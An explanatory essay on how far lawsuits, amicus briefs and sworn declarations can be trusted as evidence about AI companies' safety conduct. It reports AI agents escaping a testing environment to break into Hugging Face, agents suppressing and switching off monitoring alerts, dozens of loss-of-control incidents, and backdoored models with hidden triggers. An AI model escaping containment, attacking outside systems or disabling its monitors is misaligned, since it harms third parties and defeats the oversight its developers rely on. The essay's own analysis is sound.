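In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped OpenAI's testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI over the hack on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint is 31 pages long, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance and that it broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

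The table sorts some of the complaint's statements by what they rest on.

| Statement in the complaint | Kind | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing" | OpenAI's reported disclosure | What the company told the state's investigators |
| OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later | OpenAI's reported disclosure | The company's own account |
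| Employees fear "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" | Quotation | A statement by current and former staff |
| OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public material | The state's own experience | The documents the state received |
| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | Inference | The state's reading of earlier warning signs |
| OpenAI misled the public and broke California law | Legal conclusion | The state's legal argument |

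The figure of more than 80 is the most useful part of the complaint. The state is very unlikely to have invented it, because OpenAI knows what it told the investigators and could immediately expose a false number. A reader can be fairly confident that OpenAI reported more than 80 incidents of some kind.

It is harder to know what the incidents were, because the opening pages give the number without the company's own wording, and "lost control" could cover anything from an agent opening a blocked web page to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. A company that watches its agents closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't. Attorney General Rob Bonta made the number sound worse in a statement quoted by The Straits Times, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which suggests the others were comparable.

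The state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI told the public about no more than a third of the incidents, which would raise serious doubts about its candour. The gap means much less if OpenAI gave investigators a broader list than the one it uses for publication. The company could settle this by publishing both definitions.

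Other passages in the complaint rest on documents that OpenAI published. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes two of them. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Readers should weigh these as company publications and go to the originals, because the complaint adds only the lawyers' choice of what to cite.

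The quotation from employees is probably accurate too, but it expresses a view about the danger of rapid AI progress in general and doesn't describe any particular test at OpenAI. The lawyers present this opinion as an established fact by introducing it with "have noted".

The state bases "entirely foreseeable" on allegations that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, that it removed their protections for testing, that the testing environment was exploitable, and that oversight was poor. OpenAI has warned about AI-powered attacks for nearly a decade, which supports the claim that it knew of the risk in general. Removing protections is less damning than it sounds, because a tester can't measure what a model is able to do if the model refuses to try. The escape proves that the environment was exploitable, but not that anyone knew this beforehand.

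So the inference depends on what OpenAI's staff saw in the weeks before July. The lawyers wrote that the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Seeing a sign and ignoring it would be reckless, while missing it could be ordinary incompetence or bad luck. The state evidently didn't know which had happened, and "ignored or missed" is more honest than "entirely foreseeable", which appears two sentences away from an accusation that OpenAI acted knowingly. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release about the suit, keeps the word "knowingly".

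OpenAI's fullest reply appears in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). A company spokesperson said that OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone over a problem that every leading AI developer had identified.

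This is an unsworn press statement, and it deserves about as much trust as the state's. The published reports are easy to verify, but what OpenAI did after July can't show whether its precautions before July were adequate. The point about other companies is stronger than it seems, because if every leading developer has had such incidents, they are weaker evidence about OpenAI in particular and stronger evidence about the whole industry. The companies could all have been careless. The spokesperson didn't dispute the number 80 in the statement as quoted.

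### Does a subpoena make a complaint more credible?

A state attorney general can demand documents from a company before suing it, whereas a private plaintiff normally has to wait until discovery. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced such a demand to OpenAI, served on 30 September, less than seven weeks before the state's complaint. In principle, the state could have drawn on OpenAI's own documents when writing the complaint.

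By its own account, the state's complaint is mostly not based on material obtained by subpoena. The state alleges that OpenAI gave it public material, "self-serving blog posts", redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and only general descriptions of selected incidents. That account is probably about right, because the state's lawyers know first-hand what they received, although "thwarted" and "self-serving" are their own characterizations. But the more OpenAI withheld, the less the state can have learned from the subpoena, and the less reason readers have to give the complaint extra weight because it followed one.

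The thin response is weak evidence that OpenAI was hiding something, because companies' lawyers routinely resist broad demands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of companies with a serious problem would hand over little in the first seven weeks, and that 60 percent of companies without one would do the same. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which would raise a reader's estimate of the probability that OpenAI had a serious problem from 20 percent to 25 percent.

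In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit from the same month, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law. The opening page lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The footnotes cite The New York Times, the BBC and ABC News. The complaint adds no information about the incidents beyond those stories, so a reader should count each incident only once.

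California's complaint is better evidence because it contains the number that OpenAI gave investigators. Only the sentence with that number deserves the extra weight, not the claims about OpenAI's culture, since nothing in the state's description of what it received suggests that it saw internal discussions. Unlike Musk, the attorney general isn't a competitor, but he is an elected official whose office had publicly vouched for its dealings with the company in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), so he had his own reasons to look tough after July.

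### Florida's footnotes

*Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and Sam Altman, concerns harm from ChatGPT, mostly to children and vulnerable adults. In its press release, the office summarised the case as one about a company that disregarded repeated warnings from internal and external experts. Florida's lawyers claim personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and plead everything else on information and belief, but they include dozens of footnotes, so readers can often see the basis for that belief.

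The lawyers allege that the free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". They give no footnote, but anyone could have checked this that day by opening the product. In the same paragraph, they claim that parents have no way to learn about their children's conversations. Two paragraphs later, they make a narrower and more credible claim, acknowledging that parental controls introduced in September 2025 can alert a parent in "limited situations" if the family has linked its accounts.

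The complaint describes researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, who posed as teenagers and asked ChatGPT about drugs, dieting and self-harm. Citing a PBS news report, it quotes the group's chief executive as reacting, "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails". But the complaint also says that ChatGPT typically gave a cursory warning before the harmful advice, so there was a weak guardrail. Other people can repeat the experiment, which makes it decent evidence about how the product behaved in 2025. It is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's safety conduct, because the company might have tested for such responses and released the model anyway, or never tested for them.

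A third allegation draws on work by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark, who presented chatbots with the problems of fictional teenagers. Florida alleges that, 90 percent of the time, the bots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month. The footnote cites a journal article on "AI therapy bots", and the percentage pools several products, so a reader can't tell from the complaint how often ChatGPT supported the plan.

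Some of the footnotes show hurried work. Florida credits a study of errors in chatbots' answers about the news to "the BBC and NPR", but the web address in the footnote refers to research by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). The lawyers also write that "executives" at OpenAI were planning in 2017 to make money, but both quotations they give come from one man's private journal, Brockman's, by way of The Times of India and the website Ars Technica.

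The passages about deaths need the most care. Florida's account of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, mostly cites the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit over his death. Its account of a shooting at Florida State University cites a complaint by a victim's widow. The chat records may well be genuine, and OpenAI would have its own copies to check the quotations against. But Florida's repetition adds no new evidence, so a reader who has already taken the Raine complaint into account should give the same passages in Florida's complaint a likelihood ratio of 1.

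### What the defendant admits

A defendant's answer gets less press attention than the complaint, but its admissions can be the most reliable statements in the pleadings. In federal court, an admission in the answer binds the defendant for the rest of the case. The plaintiff no longer has to prove the point, and the defendant can't offer evidence against it unless the judge lets it amend the answer. In a different lawsuit, the same admission is only evidence, and the company can try to explain it away.

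Companies don't admit damaging facts lightly, so such an admission might deserve a ratio of 50 or more. Most admissions concern uncontroversial facts, such as that the company has its headquarters in San Francisco or that a blog post contains the words quoted from it. A denial is very weak evidence, because a lawyer may deny a whole paragraph over one adjective. A statement that the defendant lacks the knowledge to admit or deny an allegation counts as a denial, but it can be more informative when the defendant should know the answer. OpenAI could plausibly say this about what Musk was thinking in 2017, but hardly about whether it reviewed its own model.

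A party's own factual claims in a pleading bind it too. OpenAI (2025) replied to Musk that April with a 100-page document combining its answer and counterclaims. It made claims about itself "upon knowledge" and about others on information and belief. In one paragraph, OpenAI stated that its board had approved a for-profit company in which investors and employees could share in profits up to a cap. This statement was useful to Musk, whose case was about the turn toward profit, and OpenAI could not later deny it in that case.

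In the same paragraph, OpenAI describes the new company as required to pursue the nonprofit's mission and subject to the nonprofit board's control. Those claims also bind OpenAI, but they favour it, so a reader should treat them as ordinary allegations. The filing's earlier statement that "OpenAI was, and has remained, committed to its mission" is too vague to count as evidence. Binding statements can also go out of date. OpenAI wrote that the capped-profit structure "remains in place today", but according to Florida's complaint, a restructuring in October 2025 removed the caps.

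Nobody had to swear to that document. OpenAI may have to swear to its answer in California's case. Section 446 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure generally requires a defendant to verify its answer under oath when the state is the plaintiff, even though the state's own complaint is unsworn. An officer could sign for the company. The law makes an exception where an admission might expose the defendant to criminal prosecution, and OpenAI's lawyers might invoke it in a case about computer break-ins.

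The oath would also be weaker than it sounds. The officer may swear to some matters only on information and belief, and because the complaint is unsworn, the rules appear to let OpenAI deny all of it in one sentence. OpenAI can also file a demurrer first and delay its answer for months. If it eventually responds paragraph by paragraph, the reply most worth checking is the one about the 80 incidents, where it would have to admit the number, deny it under oath, or explain what it had told the state.

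## Amicus briefs: what outsiders tell the court

The people who file amicus briefs, called amici, are not parties to the case. They want the judge to consider something the parties left out, or to hear one side's argument again from someone more appealing. No party has to answer an amicus brief, whereas OpenAI has to respond to California's complaint. Amici don't make their claims under oath or face cross-examination. The main formal restraint in federal court, as with a complaint, is that the signing lawyer certifies having made a reasonable inquiry.

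### Who may file, and what they must disclose

The Supreme Court accepts nearly every amicus brief, and since 2023 filers haven't needed the parties' consent. They must disclose whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and whether anyone else helped pay for it. Federal appeals courts have a similar disclosure rule. No national rule covers trial courts, so each judge decides whether to let outsiders file. Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote in a 2020 case that trial judges have "broad discretion" to decide this, and Encode, a youth-led AI safety group, cited her words when it asked to file a brief in *Musk v. Altman*. In its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), Encode also voluntarily made the usual disclosure that no party's lawyer had written any of the brief and no outsider had paid for it.

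Such a disclosure leaves out how the amici came to be involved. *The Amicus Machine* (Larsen and Devins, 2016) describes specialist Supreme Court lawyers who "wrangle" suitable amici and "whisper" to them to coordinate the message. A lawyer can do both without writing or paying for any of the brief. So ten briefs on the same side may come from groups that each decided independently to file, or from groups that one lawyer recruited.

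### Amicus facts

Amici often make factual claims as well as legal arguments. Allison Orr Larsen, a law professor at William & Mary, is the best-known critic of this practice. *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (Larsen 2014) is mainly about "legislative facts", general claims about the world that a court may need when it makes a legal rule, such as whether violent video games harm children. At a trial, an expert witness would present the research and the other side could question her, but in the Supreme Court an interest group can put the same research in a brief late in the case. Larsen found amici who cited studies they had paid for, and others who cited figures available only from their own files. A group's name can also mislead. The American College of Pediatricians, for example, is a socially conservative group founded in opposition to the similarly named American Academy of Pediatrics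 over adoption by gay couples.

Larsen counted how often the justices cited amicus briefs for facts. *Research Results to present at Protecting Science in the Courts* (Larsen, 2019) repeats the count for later decisions.

| | Five years before the 2014 article | October 2013 to the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to amicus briefs that supported a factual claim | 1 in 5 | 277 of 548, about half |
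| Factual claims that a party had contested | Less than a third | 7% |
| Factual claims for which the justice cited only the brief | More than two thirds | 63% |

In the later period, a justice cited evidence from the trial record alongside the brief for only 15 of the 277 claims.

These numbers show that hardly anyone tests amicus facts, but they don't measure how often the facts are wrong. The largest group of claims in the later count described common practices, in an industry or more generally, and the parties may have left many of these unchallenged because nobody doubted them. Larsen relies on a handful of case studies for evidence of errors and weak sources.

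Most scholars who have written on the subject disagree with Larsen, as she acknowledges. Justice Stephen Breyer said that such briefs make judges "not experts but educated lay persons" on technical matters. Samuel Alito, then an appeals judge, wrote in 2002 that amici can collect useful background even when a party has good lawyers. Others rely on the opposing party to correct mistakes. Larsen replies that parties now face too many briefs to check them all, and her 7 percent figure suggests they seldom try.

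Breyer's defence is strongest for general facts. An outside researcher could usefully explain to a judge how companies test a model for dangerous abilities, but could only repeat what others have reported about whether OpenAI ran such a test on a particular model. Someone who was there would know more, but a court normally wants to hear from such a witness under oath.

### The twelve former OpenAI employees

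Twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file a brief in Musk's case on 11 April 2025. They had worked at the company at various times between 2018 and 2024, and most had held jobs in safety research or policy, according to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. One of them, Todor Markov, also gave his own account in a sworn declaration filed with the brief.

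At the time, OpenAI planned to transfer control of its business from its nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would keep shares. The twelve argued that this would "fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted by NBC San Diego.

The signers' safety argument concerned a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any other careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes their prediction that shareholders would instead push the company to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety". Readers can judge the reasoning behind this prediction about incentives without trusting the signers. OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025, announcing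 that the nonprofit would stay in control, so the prediction was never tested in its original form.

Other parts of the brief rested on public material, such as the charter and Altman's testimony to the Senate in May 2023, though the signers were well placed to interpret it.

Only insiders could describe how OpenAI talked about the nonprofit to its own staff. The twelve described a company-wide meeting around the end of 2020 at which Altman called the nonprofit's oversight "critical" to putting safety ahead of short-term profit, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit*. They also wrote that OpenAI used its structure to recruit people who worried about AI risk, and that some of them turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because of it.

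The account of the meeting deserves some weight because many people must have attended, and OpenAI could have used notes or a recording to contradict an invented quotation. The recruitment claim is vaguer, but a person knows better than anyone else what persuaded her to take a job. Both are evidence about what OpenAI promised, but not about whether it tested its models properly. The brief was mainly about who should control the company.

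### Why the judge refused it

Judge Gonzalez Rogers turned the twelve down on 1 May 2025, in a footnote to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025). She wrote that their brief "contains factual assertions" and didn't help her understand the legal issues she needed to decide.

This was almost inevitable because she was ruling on motions to dismiss, where Musk's factual allegations already counted as true, so more facts from outsiders couldn't help him. These facts were also only loosely related to Musk's claims, which depended on what OpenAI's founders had promised him. In the same order, the judge dismissed his false advertising claim because he hadn't shown that he relied on OpenAI's public statements, some of which he had helped to write. What Altman told employees in 2020, well after Musk had left the board, would have mattered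 even less.

So the judge refused the brief because it described what insiders had seen and heard, which was also what made it interesting to the public. She didn't find the account false or the signers unreliable, so the refusal shouldn't change a reader's estimate of what happened at OpenAI (it has a likelihood ratio of 1). Because the brief was refused, OpenAI had no occasion to rebut it in court, and its silence there isn't an admission. In its press statement, as quoted by Goldman, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and didn't address the meeting.

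Some readers thought the refusal was unfair. In a forum discussion, *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, one commenter replied that the twelve were trying to get around the rules of evidence, and that Musk could simply have asked them to testify. That seems right, because if the judge had accepted the brief as a source of facts, OpenAI would have faced twelve accusers it could not question. Larsen makes the same complaint about the Supreme Court. One of the signers, Rosie Campbell, did later testify.

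### Why Encode got in

Four months before the twelve filed, Encode had asked to submit a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction against the restructuring. The judge accepted that brief, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*. Both briefs made much the same argument, that a charity should control OpenAI's technology for the sake of safety.

Musk's side consented to Encode's brief, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not.

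Timing is a better explanation. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction has to consider the public interest, and looks at evidence as well as legal argument. Encode's brief addressed the public interest directly. The twelve filed after the judge had refused the injunction, and their brief addressed a question that was no longer before her.

The briefs' content probably mattered too. Encode relied on opinion polls, OpenAI's tax return, its charter and other published documents, all of which OpenAI's lawyers could check, while the twelve described meetings and conversations. But poll results are also factual assertions, so the judge can't have refused the twelve's brief only because it asserted facts. Her footnote tied the refusal to the motions then before her, which suggests that the twelve would have had a better chance in December. One footnote is weak evidence, though, and she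 might have disliked unsworn accounts of meetings at any stage.

It is also hard to tell whether Encode influenced her. In her March 2025 ruling, she said the public interest at stake likely justified a faster trial, Law360 reported, but Musk had to argue about the public interest regardless of Encode's brief.

The brief the judge accepted is the less useful of the two as evidence about safety conduct. Its best item is an October 2022 text message in which Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". The message is good evidence that Altman described the board as having this power, but it doesn't show how the board would have used that power. OpenAI had also already published the message on its own website.

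### The employees who backed Anthropic

On 9 March 2026, hours after Anthropic sued the Department of War for labelling it a "supply chain risk", more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). The best-known signer was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The employees signed in a personal capacity, so the brief isn't evidence of either company's position (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google*).

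Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The employees called the government's response an "improper and arbitrary use of power". OnMSFT reported that they also wrote that AI developers often put technical and contractual limits on their systems to prevent misuse. They argued that the Pentagon had other options if it disliked Anthropic's limits, and that punishing a company for such limits would make researchers less willing to discuss the risks of AI openly.

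Three days later, Lin's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2026) granted all five pending requests, presumably including this one, and let anyone else file a brief on the injunction without asking permission. She gave no reasons. Like Encode, these amici were writing about an injunction. Lin and Gonzalez Rogers sit on the same federal trial court, so the difference shows how much the treatment of amicus briefs depends on the judge and the motion.

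Lin granted the injunction later that month. In the introduction to her opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she wrote that "numerous amici" had described harm to the public, including a chilling effect on discussion of AI safety. This matches the employees' argument, although she didn't single them out there. She also quoted an amicus brief's phrase "attempted corporate murder", but cited "the evidence" for her own, milder conclusion that the measures would cripple Anthropic. She cited the company's declarations for how Anthropic trains Claude and restricts its use.

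Lin therefore used the briefs to assess the wider consequences of the government's action and looked elsewhere for facts about the company. Readers have good reason to do the same, because the signers worked for Anthropic's competitors and had no obvious way of knowing how well it tested its models. Lin ruled for Anthropic again in August, on its free speech claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). That ruling concerned why the government punished the company and was not a finding that Claude is safe.

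### What a signature shows

News reports about both briefs led with the number of signers, and there is a reasonable argument that the number matters. AI researchers understand the subject and risk their reputations by signing, so if one expert's statement is decent evidence, the agreement of twelve or thirty should be very strong evidence.

Each step is true to some extent, but the conclusion requires the signers to be separate sources. A signature shows that a person was willing to be named and agreed with the text enough to sign it, but not that she witnessed every event in it. Some of the twelve may not have worked at OpenAI at the end of 2020, and they can't confirm what Altman said at the meeting, however honest they are.

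Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single first-hand account of the meeting has a likelihood ratio of 3. Twelve independent accounts would multiply the odds by more than 500,000. If only three signers attended, and they had agreed on the wording with the others before signing, the combined ratio might be about 6. A reader who started at 20 percent would end at 60 percent, still far from certain. For a better estimate, the reader would need to know who attended, which is often hard to tell from a joint brief.

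Signatures are better evidence of opinion. Twelve signatures nearly prove that some of OpenAI's former safety staff thought the restructuring would betray its mission. But they are poor evidence that most former staff thought so, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign. If OpenAI had 1,000 former employees (another invented number) and 2 percent of them held this view, that would be 20 people, more than the twelve who signed. The same goes for the 30 or so supporters of Anthropic, who came from two companies with many thousands of employees.

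Dean and his co-signers can speak with authority on whether current models are reliable enough for a given task, but their expertise gives them no special knowledge of why the Pentagon acted as it did.

The signers' interests also make the brief harder to weigh, because critics and supporters can both cite them. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and OpenAI pointed out in its statement that "some of these former employees" worked there. But Markov told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

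Both probably give the money too much weight. One brief was unlikely to have much effect on the outcome of Musk's case, so signing it put only a small fraction of Markov's savings at risk, and Anthropic could expect an equally small benefit. The social consequences were more immediate. A signer could lose friends at OpenAI and gain admirers among people who worry about AI risk, and an outsider can't easily tell which mattered more. Markov also wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk", and The Decoder quoted him as saying that the nonprofit needed to keep control. That position fit his new job, but a sincere believer in OpenAI's charter would say the same thing.

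The OpenAI and Google employees helped a competitor of their employers, which is some evidence that they meant what they wrote. But they also had an interest in the outcome, because if the government could blacklist Anthropic for limiting the use of its model, it could do the same to OpenAI or Google. The signers warned of "serious ramifications for our industry".

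## Sworn declarations: written statements under penalty of perjury

Todor Markov, one of the twelve former OpenAI employees, took little legal risk by signing their brief. He also signed an accompanying declaration, and a deliberate lie there could have been a crime. Federal courts have accepted declarations in place of affidavits since the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 94-550* (1976), which added section 1746 to Title 28 of the US Code. The witness dates the statement and declares "under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct", using the wording in FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 1746*. Congress called these statements "unsworn" because nobody administers an oath, but gave them the same force as sworn ones. Lawyers and journalists usually call both kinds sworn.

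A witness is supposed to have personal knowledge of what she declares. Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires this at summary judgment, along with facts that would be admissible at trial. The federal court in Northern California, where Musk sued OpenAI and Anthropic sued the Department of War, has a local rule that declarations may contain only facts and must avoid conclusions and argument. A witness who states something on information and belief has to give the basis for it. Judges can strike material that breaks the rule, but they often disregard it instead, so plenty of argument remains in sworn declarations on the public file.

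### How lawyers make a declaration

A lawyer usually writes the first draft of a declaration. She knows which facts the motion needs, interviews the witness, and turns the answers into numbered paragraphs for the witness to correct and sign. This is proper, and a lawyer may not knowingly file a false statement. But the wording may be the lawyer's, so readers shouldn't rely too heavily on an exact phrase.

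A declarant also chooses which subjects to cover. A vice-president could truthfully swear that her company tested a model for three weeks and leave out that the testers had asked for eight. Nobody questions her when she makes the declaration. The other side can file a competing declaration or seek to depose her, but only if it suspects that something is missing.

Readers can sometimes spot what a declaration leaves out. If an executive swears that the safety team "reviewed" a release but doesn't say the team approved it, the approval may have been late, conditional or absent. The omission doesn't prove this, since the lawyer may have thought approval was irrelevant to the motion.

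### When judges decide on paper

Judges often rule on a preliminary injunction from declarations alone, because the plaintiff says it will suffer harm long before a trial. The Supreme Court accepted in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that procedures at this stage are less formal and the evidence less complete than at trial. Federal judges in the western states may rely on hearsay that a jury could not hear. Among other things, the plaintiff has to show that it will probably win, but it does not have to prove its case yet.

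Litigation can move very fast. Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026, and Judge Lin's timetable, set out in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, gave the government until 17 March to respond and Anthropic until 20 March to reply. The government's last declaration was due on the morning of 24 March, a few hours before the hearing, and Lin ruled two days later.

Summary judgment is also decided on written evidence, but the rules of evidence are stricter because it can end the case. The judge can't choose between believable witnesses, so one specific, first-hand declaration can be enough to defeat the motion. If a party could defeat the motion this way but doesn't file such a declaration, that failure can be stronger evidence than the opposing declaration it left unanswered.

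### Would anyone risk perjury?

The maximum sentence for federal perjury is five years, and prosecutors can charge people over declarations, as the Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, part of an archived manual, confirms. The threat of prison is a reason to believe an executive's sworn denial only if prosecution is reasonably likely, a prosecutor could prove the statement false, and the statement asserts a fact.

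Prosecutors rarely charge people with perjury. In the year to September 1997, federal prosecutors filed close to 50,000 criminal cases, and fewer than a hundred were for perjury, according to Justice Department figures that the press reported during the Clinton impeachment. The figure is old, and it includes lies told to grand juries and in criminal trials, so civil declarations can account for only some of it. A company that thinks its opponent's witness lied can't prosecute the witness and generally can't sue over the lie.

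The low number of prosecutions doesn't prove that people lie freely in declarations, because it would also be low if the threat worked well. Nobody knows how many declarations are false. Even a tiny chance of prison may deter some executives. Federal officials have less to fear, because the Justice Department both prosecutes perjury and defends their agencies in court, so it is unlikely to look for errors in a declaration that helps the government's case.

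Perjury is also hard to prove. A prosecutor has to show that the witness knew the statement was false, which is difficult when the statement is "I was not aware of any skipped review". The statement must also be false, not just misleading. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had once had one, which was true, and didn't mention his own. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked a follow-up question, which a written declaration doesn't allow.

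Perjury would be hard to prove for many of the statements that readers would most like to rely on. For example, "Our testing was rigorous" is an opinion, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the witness didn't hold it.

Swearing to a statement adds more to its credibility when the statement is about specific facts that others can check. An executive who swears that the board voted on 4 March to delay a release takes a risk if the other side has the minutes. She probably worries less about prison than about the judge deciding the case, who may stop believing her. At summary judgment, the judge can also make her company pay the other side's costs for a declaration filed in bad faith. So the first thing to ask about a sworn statement is who could have exposed it as false, and whether they had a reason to.

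### Markov's three pages

Markov's declaration of April 2025 was three pages long, according to Fortune (2025). It concerned OpenAI's practice of making departing employees promise never to disparage the company. Those who wouldn't sign could lose shares they had already earned. According to Futurism, Markov relied on two events. Altman told staff at an all-hands meeting that he had not known about the clause, and Vox then published leaked documents showing that he had signed off on it. Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees". He thought Altman was very likely lying to them about other important subjects too, including OpenAI's commitment to building safe artificial general intelligence.

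The declaration's account of what Altman said at the meeting deserves a good deal of trust. It describes an event, which Markov knew first-hand if he was there, and OpenAI could have rebutted a made-up story with a recording or statements from others who attended. The account has some bearing on safety conduct, because people who have promised not to criticise a company can't easily warn outsiders about how it tests its models.

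Whether Altman already knew about the clause is a separate question, and Markov's oath adds almost nothing to the answer because he was relying on documents that anyone could read in Vox. Altman said publicly in 2024 that he had not known about the clause and should have, and chief executives do sign papers they haven't read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Altman would certainly have signed the documents if he knew about the clause, and that if he didn't, there was a 30 percent chance he would have signed them without noticing it. His signature then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, which takes a reader from even odds that he knew to 77 percent, with or without Markov's declaration.

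"Low integrity" is an opinion, and the court's local rule tells witnesses to leave such conclusions out. Markov may sincerely hold it, but no document could disprove it. His inference about other subjects is weaker still. Someone who has lied to his staff once is more likely than average to lie again, but that doesn't show which of his other statements were false. Markov's argument, as reported, also isn't about any particular safety test or promise.

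Markov's job at Anthropic and his savings in OpenAI shares gave him conflicting interests in making this declaration, as they did in signing the brief. OpenAI knew what shares he held, so he probably didn't invent them. The two interests roughly cancel out, but a third may matter more than either.

 

According to Futurism, the clause had applied to Markov himself, so he was accusing Altman of lying about something that could have cost Markov money. That grievance gives him a motive to judge Altman harshly, but it makes his account of the meeting only slightly less reliable, because so many other people could contradict it.

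Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the former employees' brief in May 2025, so Markov's declaration no longer had a brief to support and was not evidence in the case. Journalists could still accurately quote it as sworn, but because of the refusal, this filing gave nobody an occasion to question Markov about it.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Department of War based its decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic responded with declarations from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder; Sarah Heck, its head of policy; and Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its government business. Michael signed two declarations of his own. The table compares them with Lin's findings in the U.S. District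 Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August.

| Subject | Anthropic's witnesses | Michael | Lin's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a deployed model | Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down | 17 March: Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. 24 March: no such claim | Anthropic has no such access, and the government didn't dispute this |
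| New versions | The department and its cloud providers test each one before approving it | 24 March: updates carry a risk | The government offered no evidence that the testing was inadequate |
| Usage limits | The contract bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic wanted a call in real time before allowing an exception | No evidence that Anthropic sought any operational role beyond these limits |

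The finding about deployed models is the strongest in the table, mainly because of how the government behaved. Ramasamy had an obvious interest in denying that Anthropic had any control, and a head of government business may rely on engineers for some of what he knows. But Claude ran on systems that the department and its contractors operated, so they were well placed to prove him wrong. Michael dropped the claim within a week. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer said he knew of no way for Anthropic to change a model without the department's consent, and that an audit was under way. Five months later, the government had produced no evidence that Anthropic could make such a change.

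Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government had a 90 percent chance of finding no evidence of access if Anthropic had none, and a 10 percent chance if it did have access. The likelihood ratio of 9 would raise a reader's confidence that Anthropic had no access from 50 to 90 percent. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company's lawyers made the same point to a federal appeals court in Washington in April, saying that it had no "kill switch". Their statement adds no further evidence, because it repeats the company's own claim.

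The finding about new versions is weaker. Testers give each model prompts that imitate the department's real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Lin accepted that this was adequate because the government filed nothing to the contrary. That makes the point "undisputed" between the parties, but specialists may still disagree with it. Researchers have built models that behave normally until a rare trigger appears, and ordinary test prompts could miss the trigger. A government expert might have said so in a declaration.

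The most useful evidence about safety conduct may be what Anthropic's witnesses said about the company's own limits. Ramasamy swore that the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons are purely contractual for the department. Anthropic can't enforce them technically or see how the department uses the model. The military version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the system can't intervene. This testimony helped Anthropic in court, where it needed to show that it had no hidden control. It is less flattering to a company known for its safety rules, because it means Anthropic would have to trust its customer to obey them.

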